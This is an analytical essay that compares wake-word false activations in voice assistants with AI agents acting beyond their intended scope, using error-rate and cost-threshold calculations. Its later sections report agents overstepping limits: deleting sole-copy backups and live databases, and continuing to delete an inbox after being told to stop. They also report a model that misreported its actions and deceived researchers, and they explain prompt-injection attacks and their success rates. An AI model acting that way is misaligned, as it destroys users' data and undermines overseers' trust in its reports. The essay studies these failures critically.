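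When the classifier replaces the wake word, it can add false activations, because the assistant can then respond to speech that contains nothing like a wake word. The number added depends mostly on how long the microphone stays open.

In a follow-up mode, the microphone stays open only briefly after each answer. Suppose an owner makes ten requests a day, and after three of them someone says something to another person before the microphone closes. With the 8.70% error rate from Chi and colleagues, the assistant would wrongly respond

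3 × 0.087 = 0.26 times a day,

or about twice a week. The earlier estimate for an Echo Dot was 4 to 9 false activations a week, so the follow-up mode would add noticeably to the total without dominating it.

An assistant that never needs a wake word has to judge everything people say. Attention Labs assumes that a smart speaker in a home picks up 100 stretches of speech an hour, of which 92 are not meant for it. Its system wrongly accepted 2.1% of such speech with a camera, and 3.8% of speech between people with sound alone. That gives

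92 × 0.021 = 1.9 to 92 × 0.038 = 3.5 errors an hour.

Over four hours a day, this comes to between 8 and 14 errors, compared with about one for the Echo Dot. An hour of continuous conversation contains many more than 100 stretches of speech, so the real difference could be larger. With a television on, the system's error rate rose to 7.8%. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.82 reduced the rate to 3.4%, but it also lowered the F1 score of the version with a camera from 0.95 to 0.92.

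The system has one clear privacy advantage over cloud verification. It makes its decision on the device, and audio that it rejects never leaves.

### Meta's "Respond without Hey Meta"

Meta's glasses have a follow-up mode called "Respond without Hey Meta". Once the wearer has said the wake word, the microphone stays on after each request until the wearer stops making requests for a while or says "Stop" or "Cancel". According to Meta, some requests, such as changing the music volume, do not keep the microphone on. The mode is unavailable during phone calls and video recording.

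Meta tells users that its glasses "will not react" if it detects speech not intended for the glasses. It also says that the glasses record and process whatever the wearer says during this time, and that a light shows when they are processing audio. The classifier needs this recording to make its decision, so a correct decision prevents an unwanted answer but not the recording. Meta's *AI GLASSES LEGAL* counts accidental activations and any background sound during an interaction as voice interactions.

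This is the mode that the main complainant in Keverenge's report of October 2026 had turned off.

### Voice models in group conversation

Newer voice models can hold an open-ended conversation, and some can listen while they speak. With one user, the model can treat most speech as meant for it. Two tests from September 2026 show how these models behave when several people are present.

*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models in a simple game with three simulated people. The four players formed two teams, each with a leader and a follower. Whenever a leader spoke, the other team's follower had to respond. The model was a follower, so it had to answer the other team's leader and stay silent after its own. Half of the test cases required silence, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

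| What the researchers tested | Correct decisions to speak or stay silent |
|---|---|
| Ten real-time voice models | 46% to 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the audio | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a transcript without speaker labels | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a transcript with speaker labels | 98% |
| GPT-Realtime, in a version with one human player | 76% |

The models failed because they could not reliably tell from the sound who was speaking. Gemini made almost no mistakes when the transcript showed which lines came from the same speaker, so the rules were not the main difficulty. Telling the models in advance that several people might be present did not help. Most of the models responded almost every time someone addressed the assistant directly, but a model that always responds would do the same.

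*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used more natural situations. The researchers wrote 2,000 scenes in which three or four people talk in a place such as a common room, with an assistant called Aria present. Each scene contained one open request for Aria and several remarks that required silence, including some that mentioned Aria without asking for anything. In one version the request named Aria, and in the other only the context showed that the request was for Aria.

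The eight models they tested, all with publicly available weights, differed widely. PersonaPlex spoke after almost every request but stayed silent only 4% of the time when it should have. MiniCPM-o 4.5 responded to 95% of the requests that named Aria and stayed silent 93% of the time when it should have. When people spoke to each other or to another device, it interrupted only 4% of the time.

Even the best result would be a problem in a living room. The scenes averaged about ten moments that required silence in 100 seconds of conversation. At MiniCPM-o's error rate of 7%, that is about 0.75 unwanted interjections per scene, or 27 an hour. This is more than 80 times the rate for the speaker set to "Alexa", which had at most 0.32 false activations an hour. The scenes contained far more remarks likely to prompt an interjection than most conversations do, and MiniCPM-o is a general voice model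 with spoken instructions, not a classifier built for this purpose. But these differences may not fully explain so large a gap.

Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the transcripts with the speakers' names. It responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria but only 30.4% of those that did not. Transcripts with speakers' names were enough in the game, where the rules determined whose turn it was, but in looser conversation the assistant's name was still very useful. The voice models responded about equally often to requests with and without the name, which could mean that they used the context or that the name had little influence on their responses.

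Both tests used synthetic speech. *MP-Bench* also had no overlapping speech or background noise, so real rooms would probably be harder.

### Does replacing the wake word reduce errors?

The best argument for replacing the wake word is that even a perfect detector would respond to a newsreader who says "Amazon". A classifier that uses the whole sentence could reject a report about a fire in the Amazon and accept a clear request from someone who forgot the wake word. The results with speaker labels suggest that better speaker recognition would remove many of the remaining errors, at least where it is clear whose turn it is.

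For now, the wake word is the better choice judging by measured error rates. In every comparison above, there were more mistakes when a model had to judge whom a person was addressing, and an assistant that can respond at any time has to make that judgment far more often. A follow-up mode adds few errors because the microphone soon closes, so it is a more reasonable compromise than letting the assistant respond at any time.

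Errors are also harder to notice when no wake word is required. After an ordinary false activation, the owner can tell from an unexpected light that something has gone wrong. In a follow-up mode, the light is supposed to be on, so it looks the same whether the device is waiting for another request or recording a remark to a friend. If the classifier correctly ignores the remark, the device gives no answer that would reveal it heard.

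Removing the wake word also makes the log harder to check. An owner who plays back a recording from an Echo can hear whether anyone said "Alexa". Without a wake word, the owner has to remember whom they were talking to, perhaps weeks later and from a few seconds of sound. Identifying false activations is harder for researchers too. Dubois and colleagues could find them by searching subtitles for the wake word, but Attention Labs needed two people to label every utterance and a third to settle disagreements. The first two sometimes disagreed about whether the assistant had made a mistake, though their agreement was high, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

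## What do these errors show about specifying when an AI should listen or act?

A voice assistant should start when someone wants its help, but a microphone cannot measure this trigger condition. The device uses the sound of the wake word as a proxy, and one decision about that sound can lead it to light up, upload audio, store a recording and act. Better detectors would solve only part of the problem. Some errors would remain even if the device never misheard a word, and some do serious harm only because one decision allows all of these steps. The company also sets the detection threshold, but other people's conversations get recorded.

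### A perfect detector would still make mistakes

A physical switch works only if somebody in the room reaches for it, which is good evidence that they want the device on. The sound of a wake word is weaker evidence, although Amazon (2018), in a letter to two US senators, called the wake word "the audio equivalent of a physical 'on' switch".

WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, an NPR story, describes two cases in which broadcasts triggered smart speakers. In 2016, an NPR programme about the Echo included the words "Alexa, turn on CNN" and an instruction to set the temperature to 70 degrees, and a listener's Echo reset the thermostat. Burger King later ran an advertisement that asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was, and Google Home speakers answered. In both cases the detectors correctly identified the wake word. They would also have been correct whenever a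 newsreader said "Amazon", which caused most of the activations of a speaker with that wake word during the news programmes that Schönherr and colleagues played.

Testing can miss such errors because the test often relies on the same proxy as the device. Dubois and colleagues counted an activation as legitimate if the captions contained the wake word. This was reasonable for measuring how often detectors mishear, but a manufacturer that tested its product this way would find nothing wrong with a speaker that obeyed the Burger King advertisement.

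Even a device designed to detect whether someone wants help must infer this from a proxy, because it can't observe the wish itself. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early attempt at this kind of detection at Microsoft. LookOut, an experimental add-on to the email program Outlook, read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. Its developers initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut's proxy for the user's goal was the wording of the email. Classifiers for device-directed speech also rely on a proxy, and a better one leaves fewer cases in which the system detects the sign but the person doesn't want help.

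Sometimes an assistant shouldn't act even when the speaker wants it to. WHYY also mentions an Echo that ordered a $170 dollhouse for a six-year-old who had asked Alexa for one. The child said the wake word and wanted the dollhouse, so neither accurate wake-word detection nor a perfect judgment of intent would have prevented the order. Whoever was paying hadn't given permission. Buying something therefore requires a narrower trigger condition than answering a question.

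### One decision, several permissions

On the Echo that Schönherr's team took apart, a single score above 0.57 turned on the light and started the upload. Starting the upload by mistake does much more harm than turning on the light by mistake, so the two steps need different thresholds, as a short calculation shows.

Let p be the probability that a request is real. If the device proceeds and the request is not real, the cost is C_false. If it does nothing and the request is real, the cost is C_missed. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of proceeding is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_missed. Proceeding is better when

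(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of the rule that also allows for costs when the decision is correct. Horvitz reached an equivalent rule for software that offers help without being asked. Under this rule, it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraud would cost much more than annoying a customer.

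The table applies the rule to three steps an assistant might take. The costs are illustrative, with a missed request set at 1.

| Step | Cost if nobody made a request | Cost of missing a real request | Probability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on a light | 0.2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Uploading audio | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Sending a message to a contact | 50 | 1 | 0.98 |

If the device is 80% sure that someone is addressing it, it should turn on the light but not upload the audio. If it is 95% sure, it should upload the audio but not send a message. If a message sent by mistake counts as a loss of 50 and a missed request as a loss of 1, sending has an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, compared with 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for not sending.

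If the device uses one threshold for every step, the designer has to choose which step to get wrong. At 0.17 the device would upload a lot of private conversation, and at 0.98 it would ignore many people who wanted a timer. The 0.17 threshold for the light is probably too low, because a light that comes on at that probability is wrong five times out of six, and people would soon stop looking at it.

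The rule also needs a true probability, which a detector's score is not, because it ignores how often people talk to the speaker. Elkan gives the correction, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose half of the wake-word-like sounds in the training data were real requests, and the device gives a sound a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. In a home where only one such sound in ten is a real request, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are

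19 × 1/9 = 2.1 to 1,

which is a probability of 0.68. The device should upload the sound in a home that matches the training data, but not in this one. Elkan's correction assumes that real requests sound the same in both homes, and so do the false ones. Even so, a manufacturer that ships one threshold to everyone will upload too readily in the homes that use the assistant least.

### Asking before acting

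Horvitz adds asking the user as a third option, besides acting and doing nothing. The system should then ask above one threshold and act without asking above a higher one.

For a voice assistant, a question is less harmless than it seems, because the device has to record the answer. Suppose that asking costs 10 if nobody wanted anything, the same as an upload, and 0.2 if somebody did, for the delay. With the message costs from the table, asking is better than doing nothing when

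0.2p + 10(1 − p) < p, or p > 0.93.

Sending without asking is better than asking only when

50(1 − p) < 0.2p + 10(1 − p), or p > 0.995.

The assistant should therefore ask before sending nearly every message. The threshold for sending without asking rises from 0.98 to 0.995, because there is now an easier way to settle the doubt. But the calculation holds only if the person hears the question and the device understands the reply.

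Horvitz also recommends that a system do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user do the rest. A voice assistant could save a message as a draft when it is unsure whether the owner asked to send it. This would keep it from sending a private conversation to someone by mistake, though the owner would have to take a few seconds to send any message they did request.

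### Who pays for which error

These formulas add up the harm from errors regardless of who is harmed. A missed request annoys the customer, who may complain or buy another brand. A false activation can also annoy the customer, but the conversation it uploads may include a guest or a child, or be about someone else.

If the manufacturer counts only 1 of the 10 units that a mistaken upload costs, perhaps because the rest falls on people who never contact it, the threshold drops to

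1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

The company's devices will then upload every sound with a probability between 0.5 and 0.91, even though these uploads do more harm than good when everyone is counted. This can happen without anyone in the company being careless, as long as the engineers receive complaints about unresponsive speakers but none from dinner guests.

Amazon told the senators that it has its own incentive to avoid false activations, because processing speech that nobody meant for Alexa is expensive, "provides no value to Amazon" and makes the product worse. This is plausible, since Amazon pays for the servers and has built a second check to cut such uploads short. But the expense of processing a few seconds of audio is small next to the harm that the wrong few seconds could do to the person speaking. Amazon's incentive is probably too weak to make it set the threshold that a bystander would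 choose.

It is less obvious what the bystander loses. The courts have mostly asked who consented, which does little to explain what a guest loses when no one asked for their consent. Privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum (2004) offers an account that does not start from consent. She argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that every social setting has norms about what information people may gather and where they may pass it on, and that respecting privacy means respecting those norms. Nissenbaum (2007) gives the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples.

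The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the principle under which it passes. For example, a guest might tell a friend in her kitchen about his brother's diagnosis. The guest is sending medical information about his brother to the friend, and the principle is confidence between friends. If the words "a lesson" then activate her smart speaker, the recipient becomes a company, and the principle becomes whatever its privacy policy allows. A request for the weather goes to the same company without breaking any norm, because the person asking meant the company to receive it.

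This explains why a false activation can wrong someone even if nobody listens to the recording, and why a notice in the owner's app does not remedy the wrong. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that clearer privacy policies cannot fix a system that expects people to understand every relevant fact when they agree.

*Who Cares?* (2025), by Frik, Zhan and colleagues, provides some evidence about what the norms are. In the study, 761 people in the United States imagined being either the owner of a smart home device or a bystander, such as a housemate, an overnight guest or a domestic worker, and rated how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data with various recipients. The odds of acceptance were 43% lower for data from a smart speaker than from a camera, and 59% lower when the recipient was the manufacturer's staff instead of the device's owner.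 Whether the owner had told the bystander about the device made no significant difference, which fits Nissenbaum's doubts about notice.

Owners and bystanders did not differ significantly in the main analysis, so the norms seem to be largely shared. They disagreed more about control of the data. Of those playing owners, 44% thought an owner could share a bystander's data, compared with 25% of those playing bystanders. Owners were also more likely to accept keeping the data until the bystander asked for its deletion (49%, compared with 39% of bystanders). Since owners choose the settings, the settings tend to reflect their more permissive view. The survey covered data sharing in general, and people would presumably find accidental recordings less acceptable.

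Nissenbaum's theory is weaker when a technology is too new to have its own norms. The analyst must then compare it with an older setting, and can still excuse a flow of information that breaks the older norms if it serves good enough ends. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), objects that this leaves so much room for argument that companies, with better lawyers and more practice, would usually win in court. Amazon, for example, has compared a false activation to a passer-by who turns at what sounds like their name, while a guest's lawyer would compare it to a hidden microphone. Amazon could also argue that keeping the recordings helps it prevent the next mistake. The theory is therefore better at explaining what a bystander loses than at settling a lawsuit, but a designer can still use it for that explanation.

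### The Portland recording

In 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, were talking about hardwood floors when their Echo recorded them and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. The employee phoned and told them to unplug their Alexa devices, which they had in every room. Amazon confirmed the incident on May 24 (Hessler, 2018, *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation*).

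Amazon explained it to the senators as a series of mishearings:

1. A word in the conversation sounded like the wake word, and the Echo activated.
2. The software interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message.
3. The Echo asked aloud, "To whom?", and the software matched more of the conversation to a name in the couple's contact list.
4. The Echo repeated the name and asked whether it was right, and the software interpreted further talk as "right".

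The first mistake must also have passed cloud verification, so there were five checks in all. If background talk had a one-in-ten chance of passing each check, and the checks were independent, all five would fail together only once in

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 times.

But the checks were not independent, because they all used sound from the same room. The two people there kept talking, which gave the software more words to misinterpret. The later steps also narrowed what the software was listening for. After "To whom?", it tried to match what it heard to a short list of names, which made a false match more likely, as with Google's recogniser and "Ok Google". The spoken questions would have helped if the couple had noticed them, but they said they had no idea the Echo was recording.

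Suppose the probability of a real request is 0.91 before the last question, or odds of 10 to 1, and someone who wants to send a message confirms it 95% of the time. If background talk sounds like "right" only 10% of the time, hearing "right" multiplies the odds by 95/10 = 9.5. This raises them to 95 to 1, a probability of 0.99, which is enough under the cost rule to send the message. If the couple's talk sounds like "right" half the time, the odds are multiplied by only 95/50 = 1.9. This raises them to 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95, which is not enough. If a designer assumes 10% when the true figure is 50%, the assistant will send messages that nobody wanted, and the confirmation step will make the design look safe.

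A useful second check has to fail for different reasons from the first. A tap on the owner's phone would work, since conversation can't trigger it. So would a spoken code, like the one Alexa can require for purchases, because people often say "right" but seldom say a four-digit number by chance. LookOut sensibly withdrew if the user did not answer. But in its hands-free mode it accepted "yeah" and "sure" as consent, so it might also have made the last mistake in the Portland case.

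Amazon said it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking conversation for a request to send a message. Asking for confirmation probably stops most such errors. But the number of complaints is only a minimum for the number of errors, because a recipient may delete a strange recording without mentioning it. WHYY reports that in 2017 a North Carolina man said his Echo had sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent. Alexa has had hundreds of millions of false activations since its introduction, so if even one in a million ended in a message, it would have sent hundreds of them.

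### Objections to stricter rules

One objection is that false activations are too rare and brief to justify any inconvenience. Amazon's figures in Garner imply about 2.4 a month per device, and most of those that Dubois and colleagues timed lasted a few seconds.

Whether this is enough depends on the cost of an upload. In the earlier comparison of Google's phone detectors, the stricter setting prevented 0.056 false activations a day and added 0.21 missed requests for an owner who makes ten requests a day. It would be worthwhile only if a mistaken upload were at least

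0.21 / 0.056 = 3.75 times as bad as a missed request.

Someone who regards a stray recording as a minor nuisance could reasonably refuse the stricter setting. For an owner who makes one request a day, the figure falls to 0.375, and the stricter setting is hard to argue against. The rates come from 2017 phone detectors and assume four hours of speech a day, so they only illustrate the objection. The objection is sound for heavy users with little to hide, but weak for almost everyone else. It also relies on averages, which matter little to someone whose stray recording included a diagnosis.

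Stricter rules also make an assistant harder to use, which most affects the people who depend on it. Someone who cannot reach a light switch loses more from a missed request than someone who finds the switch inconvenient. People with unusual speech may score lower with the detector, so a higher threshold would exclude them first. Amazon acknowledges that accents and speech patterns can cause Alexa to misinterpret a command.

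The cost rule can account for this, because the cost of a missed request need not be 1. If a person has fallen and is trying to call a relative, a missed request might cost 50, as much as a mistaken message, and the threshold for placing the call drops from 0.98 to 0.5. That is a reason to let owners adjust the settings, as LookOut did by letting users enter their own costs or thresholds, and to offer ways to confirm other than tapping a screen. But a disabled owner's guests have the same interest in privacy as anyone else's guests, so the low threshold for urgent calls should not apply to every upload.

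The objection I find hardest to answer, which can't be reduced to a threshold, is that people can at least understand a crude trigger. Anyone can learn that the device is supposed to wait for "Alexa", notice when it didn't and test it by reading aloud. They would have no such rule if the device acted on the probability that somebody wants help. Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues, in *Use Case* (2018), point out that most people already don't understand when a smart device is listening, and that removing the trigger word would leave them with even less to go on. They also ask whether one conversation can belong to several contexts at once, and whether the people in it might disagree about which. A system that tried to follow Nissenbaum's norms directly would have to answer those questions in real time.

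This is a good argument for keeping the wake word, but not for letting it authorize every action. As Horvitz notes, designers can set thresholds directly without having the system calculate expected losses. An assistant could require the wake word before it lights up, a second check on the device before it uploads anything, and a code or a tap before it sends a message or spends money. Owners could learn these three rules quickly, and researchers could test each one separately.

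## Do AI agents act outside their intended conditions in the same way?

AI agents and voice assistants are only partly alike in this respect. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row, without a person approving each one. Like voice assistants, agents can act when nobody wants them to, and their makers must also balance acting too readily against acting too rarely. But a wake-word detector usually activates falsely because it mistakes another sound for the wake word, while an agent may interpret its instructions correctly and still misjudge their scope. An agent's mistake can also lead to further actions, and there is no agreed error rate for agents comparable to false activations per hour.

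### Calling a tool when none fits

A language model acts by calling tools, which are programs such as a weather service or a customer database. If it calls one for a question that none of its tools can answer, the error is similar to a smart speaker activating when nobody has said the wake word.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* introduced the usual test of tool calling. In the test's irrelevance category, the model receives tools that don't fit the question and should call none of them. The table shows some of the scores from the official leaderboard as updated on April 12, 2026, which LLM Reference's *BFCL* reproduces.

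| Model | Irrelevance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.3% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 85.0% | 72.4% |
| o3 | 84.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.4% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 67.0% | 56.7% |

GPT-5-nano, a small model, was the best of the six at not calling a tool when none was relevant, but the worst overall. A model that rarely called any tool would also do well on this measure, just as a smart speaker with a very high activation threshold would have few false activations. All six models are older than the best ones now available.

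The test is also fairly easy, because the tools often have nothing to do with the question. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) uses subtler mismatches. For example, a model with access only to student records might get a question about grades. The model can call a tool, ask for missing information, say it can't answer, or answer directly. All 3,652 test questions need a tool, so answering directly is always wrong. The questions started as requests that a tool could fulfil. A language model then removed a necessary detail from some and replaced others with related requests that the tool couldn't fulfil.

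GPT-4-Turbo chose correctly 64% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. On the Berkeley irrelevance test, GPT-4-Turbo scored 36% and GPT-4o 84%, so a good score on one test doesn't guarantee restraint on the other. Some models called tools that didn't exist. When a question came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B chose a tool call 67% of the time and GPT-4o 26%, but the sample used for the GPT models had only 18 such questions. The makers of these models have since replaced them.

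Training a model to hold back can make it worse at making correct calls. When Ross and colleagues added examples of holding back to the training data of a model with 4 billion parameters, its When2Call accuracy rose from 48% to 68%, but its accuracy at making correct calls fell from 58% to 52%. A second method, which trained a model twice the size on pairs of better and worse responses, raised When2Call accuracy from 49% to 70% and kept accuracy on correct calls at about 62%. In the terms used for detectors, the second method produced a better trade-off curve, while part of the first method's gain came from moving along the existing curve.

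A language model can also ask what the user meant, which a wake-word detector can't. An unnecessary tool call may do no harm if it only looks up the weather.

### Offering help that nobody requested

A proactive assistant watches what someone does on a computer or phone and offers help without being asked. Like a voice assistant with no wake word, it has to infer when the person wants help.

An AI agent can be designed much like a smart speaker, with a small model that decides when to activate a large one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, describe an earlier demonstration program that had a large language model check the user's activity every 15 seconds. They replaced this check with a small model that scores each event, such as opening a file, and activates the large model only if the score reaches 0.5. With one language model,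 Qwen3-8B, the share of suggestions that the benchmark's automatic judge accepted rose from 15% to 57%. The assistant still caught 97% of the occasions for help, down from 99%.

Researchers in this field often report a "false-alarm rate", but it isn't an hourly rate. *PRISM* (2026) gives 50.2% for an earlier assistant and 22.9% for its own. Each figure is the share of suggestions that were wrong, so it corresponds to the share of a speaker's activations that are false. As with speakers, that share depends on how often people want help. In the data that Liu and colleagues used for training, most events called for help, which is almost certainly not true of an ordinary working day. In real use, a larger share of suggestions would probably be unwanted.

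Yandex compares its wake-word detectors at a rate of one false activation in ten hours. To interrupt wrongly no more often than that, an assistant that checks 240 times an hour could make at most one mistake in 2,400 checks.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed human judgments. Ten models acted as assistants to 50 fictional people. At each test point, a model saw recent events such as emails and calendar entries, could search the person's files, and then acted or did nothing. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses. They rated 72.9% of responses acceptable for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, and 69.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

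Of the 3,575 rejected responses, 2,188 came too early or went too far. That is 27% of all responses, ten times the share in which a model wrongly did nothing (2.7%). The models also often helped too late or too little. Still, as with smart speakers, the makers seem to have favoured responding too often over responding too rarely. Qwen3.8-27B did nothing in only 0.4% of cases and never did so wrongly, yet only 55% of its responses were acceptable. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30% of cases, and about a quarter of those were mistakes.

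Most of the responses only drew the person's attention to something. In 16%, the model changed the person's commitments or did something with outside effects. Someone can glance at a premature reminder and move on, but a premature booking may cost them money.

Proactive assistants also rely on proxies for whether a user needs help. *ProAgentBench* (2026) gives the example of a user with several browser tabs open. When prompted for a direct answer, a model correctly answered that the user needed no help. When prompted to reason step by step, it inferred from the number of tabs that the user might be overwhelmed, and wrongly decided to help.

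It can also be unclear whether an offer of help was a mistake. In *ProAgent* (2025), the system offered price comparisons to people looking at products. Annotators had marked these moments as not calling for help, but some users might have welcomed the offer. Reviewers can check a recording for a wake word, but they can't tell from it whether somebody wanted a price comparison.

### Doing more than the task requires

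When an AI agent exceeds its task, someone has usually given it a real request. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, but another was an old backup containing the only copy of the access details for a live database. Three of the four agents deleted it.

The team calls an action overeager if the user did not authorise it and it either changes something or reads a sensitive file. They ran about 7,500 tests on 500 tasks, and software checked each run against a list of forbidden actions. The table shows how often an agent took at least one forbidden action.

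| Agent product | With Sonnet 4.6 | With MiniMax-M2.7 | With GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its task 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The team tested the products without the permission checks that would normally stop some of these actions, so the figures describe what agents do when unrestricted. The figures may also be too high, because a person who reviewed a sample of 50 runs found that about a quarter of those the software had flagged were acceptable.

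Stating an agent's limits in the prompt can help keep it within its task. In 76 matched pairs of tasks, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never exceeded its task when the prompt stated the limits, but did so 17% of the time when researchers deleted them. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 4% with the limits and 16% without them. In the larger set of tasks, which also varied in several other ways, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Speaker owners can't give a detector a similar instruction, such as to ignore the phrase "a letter".

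Instructions do not always stop an agent, however. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Qu and colleagues mention two worse losses. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 a coding agent erased the live database of the company PocketOS and its backup.

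Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on the company's internal log of such incidents. One user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, much as a detector responds to the nearest-sounding word. In another case, the agent understood the words but misjudged how much they permitted. A user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate versions of a codebase), and the agent set about deleting the copies on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

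Anthropic distinguishes this overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Honest mistakes are closer to false activations in the strict sense, because the agent is wrong about a fact. Anthropic also documented overeager behaviour in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with that model.

Such problems have also stopped a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,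 and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't show how often either one exceeded its task. But exceeding a task is worse when the agent also misreports what it did, because the user may have no sign that anything went wrong. By contrast, an Echo that activates by mistake still turns on its light and usually leaves an entry in the log.

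### Text that an agent treats as an instruction

The Burger King advertisement got Google Home speakers to answer although nobody in the room had made a request. An agent that reads web pages or emails can make a similar mistake. Its language model receives the user's request and the text of the page in the same conversation, so the model may treat a sentence on the page as a command, which engineers call prompt injection.

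An AI agent has one advantage over a smart speaker, which is that the software that fetches a web page can keep track of where the text came from, while a microphone picks up a person and a television in the same way. A developer can then add a separate check that compares the agent's next action with the user's request without using the page's text.

The main difference is that broadcasts mostly set off speakers by accident, whereas prompt injection is deliberate, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. Test results therefore measure how well an agent resists particular attacks, not how often it goes wrong in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models with an automatic check switched on. Against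 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's own check and 19% without one. The results cover software from July 2026, and both companies have released newer models since.

### Notetakers and people who never agreed

AI notetakers record and transcribe meetings, usually by joining a video call as an extra participant. In *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, Jennifer Ruehr of the law firm Hintze Law writes that plaintiffs claim Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations, and that a complaint against Granola alleges its notetaking bot joined video calls without participants knowing. Ruehr advises companies to assess such tools for wiretap risks.

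When an AI notetaker joins a call unnoticed, the other participants are in much the same position as Lorlie Tesoriero in Garner v. Amazon, who had accepted no terms with the company. They may have even less warning, since she knew there was an Alexa device in her home. But this can happen without any technical error. If one participant has set the notetaker to join every meeting, it starts when that person intended. A better detector would not help, because the problem is that one person's permission is treated as everyone's. The notetaker may also record a whole meeting, whereas a false activation captures a few seconds.

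### Where the comparison holds

The table compares the two kinds of system on the points where the cases above are most alike or most different.

| | Wake-word detector | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it relies on | A sound that resembles the wake word | Signs of what the user wants or permits |
| What stricter settings cost | Missed wake words | Unfinished tasks and more questions |
| Typical mistake | Takes one sound for another | Takes a request to cover more than it does |
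| Whether stating limits helps | No, the owner can only change the settings | Often, but not reliably |
| How long a mistake lasts | Usually seconds | Until the task ends or somebody stops it |
| Who may suffer | Anyone within earshot | The user, and anyone whose data or systems the agent can reach |

As the first two rows show, voice assistants and AI agents both act on a proxy for what a person wants, and both can avoid unwanted actions by doing less. The threshold rule therefore applies to agents too, and the threshold should be higher for deleting a database than for reading a file.

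Duration matters more than it may seem. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in one action out of 1,000, and each action is independent. The chance that it does so at least once in a task of n actions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 1% for 10 actions, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. An agent that seems safe on short tasks may be unsafe on long ones without having changed at all.

Real mistakes are not independent. If an agent wrongly decides early on that a shared server is a test copy, its next 50 actions may all be wrong for the same reason. Mistakes then affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts but do more damage in each. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 places on a computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips, but an automatic check stopped it.

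The Portland recording is the closest a voice assistant came to this, but it took several mishearings because the Echo asked two questions along the way. With an agent that has broad permissions, one mistake may be enough.

### People who approve everything

One safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action. Claude Code used to do this by default, and Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

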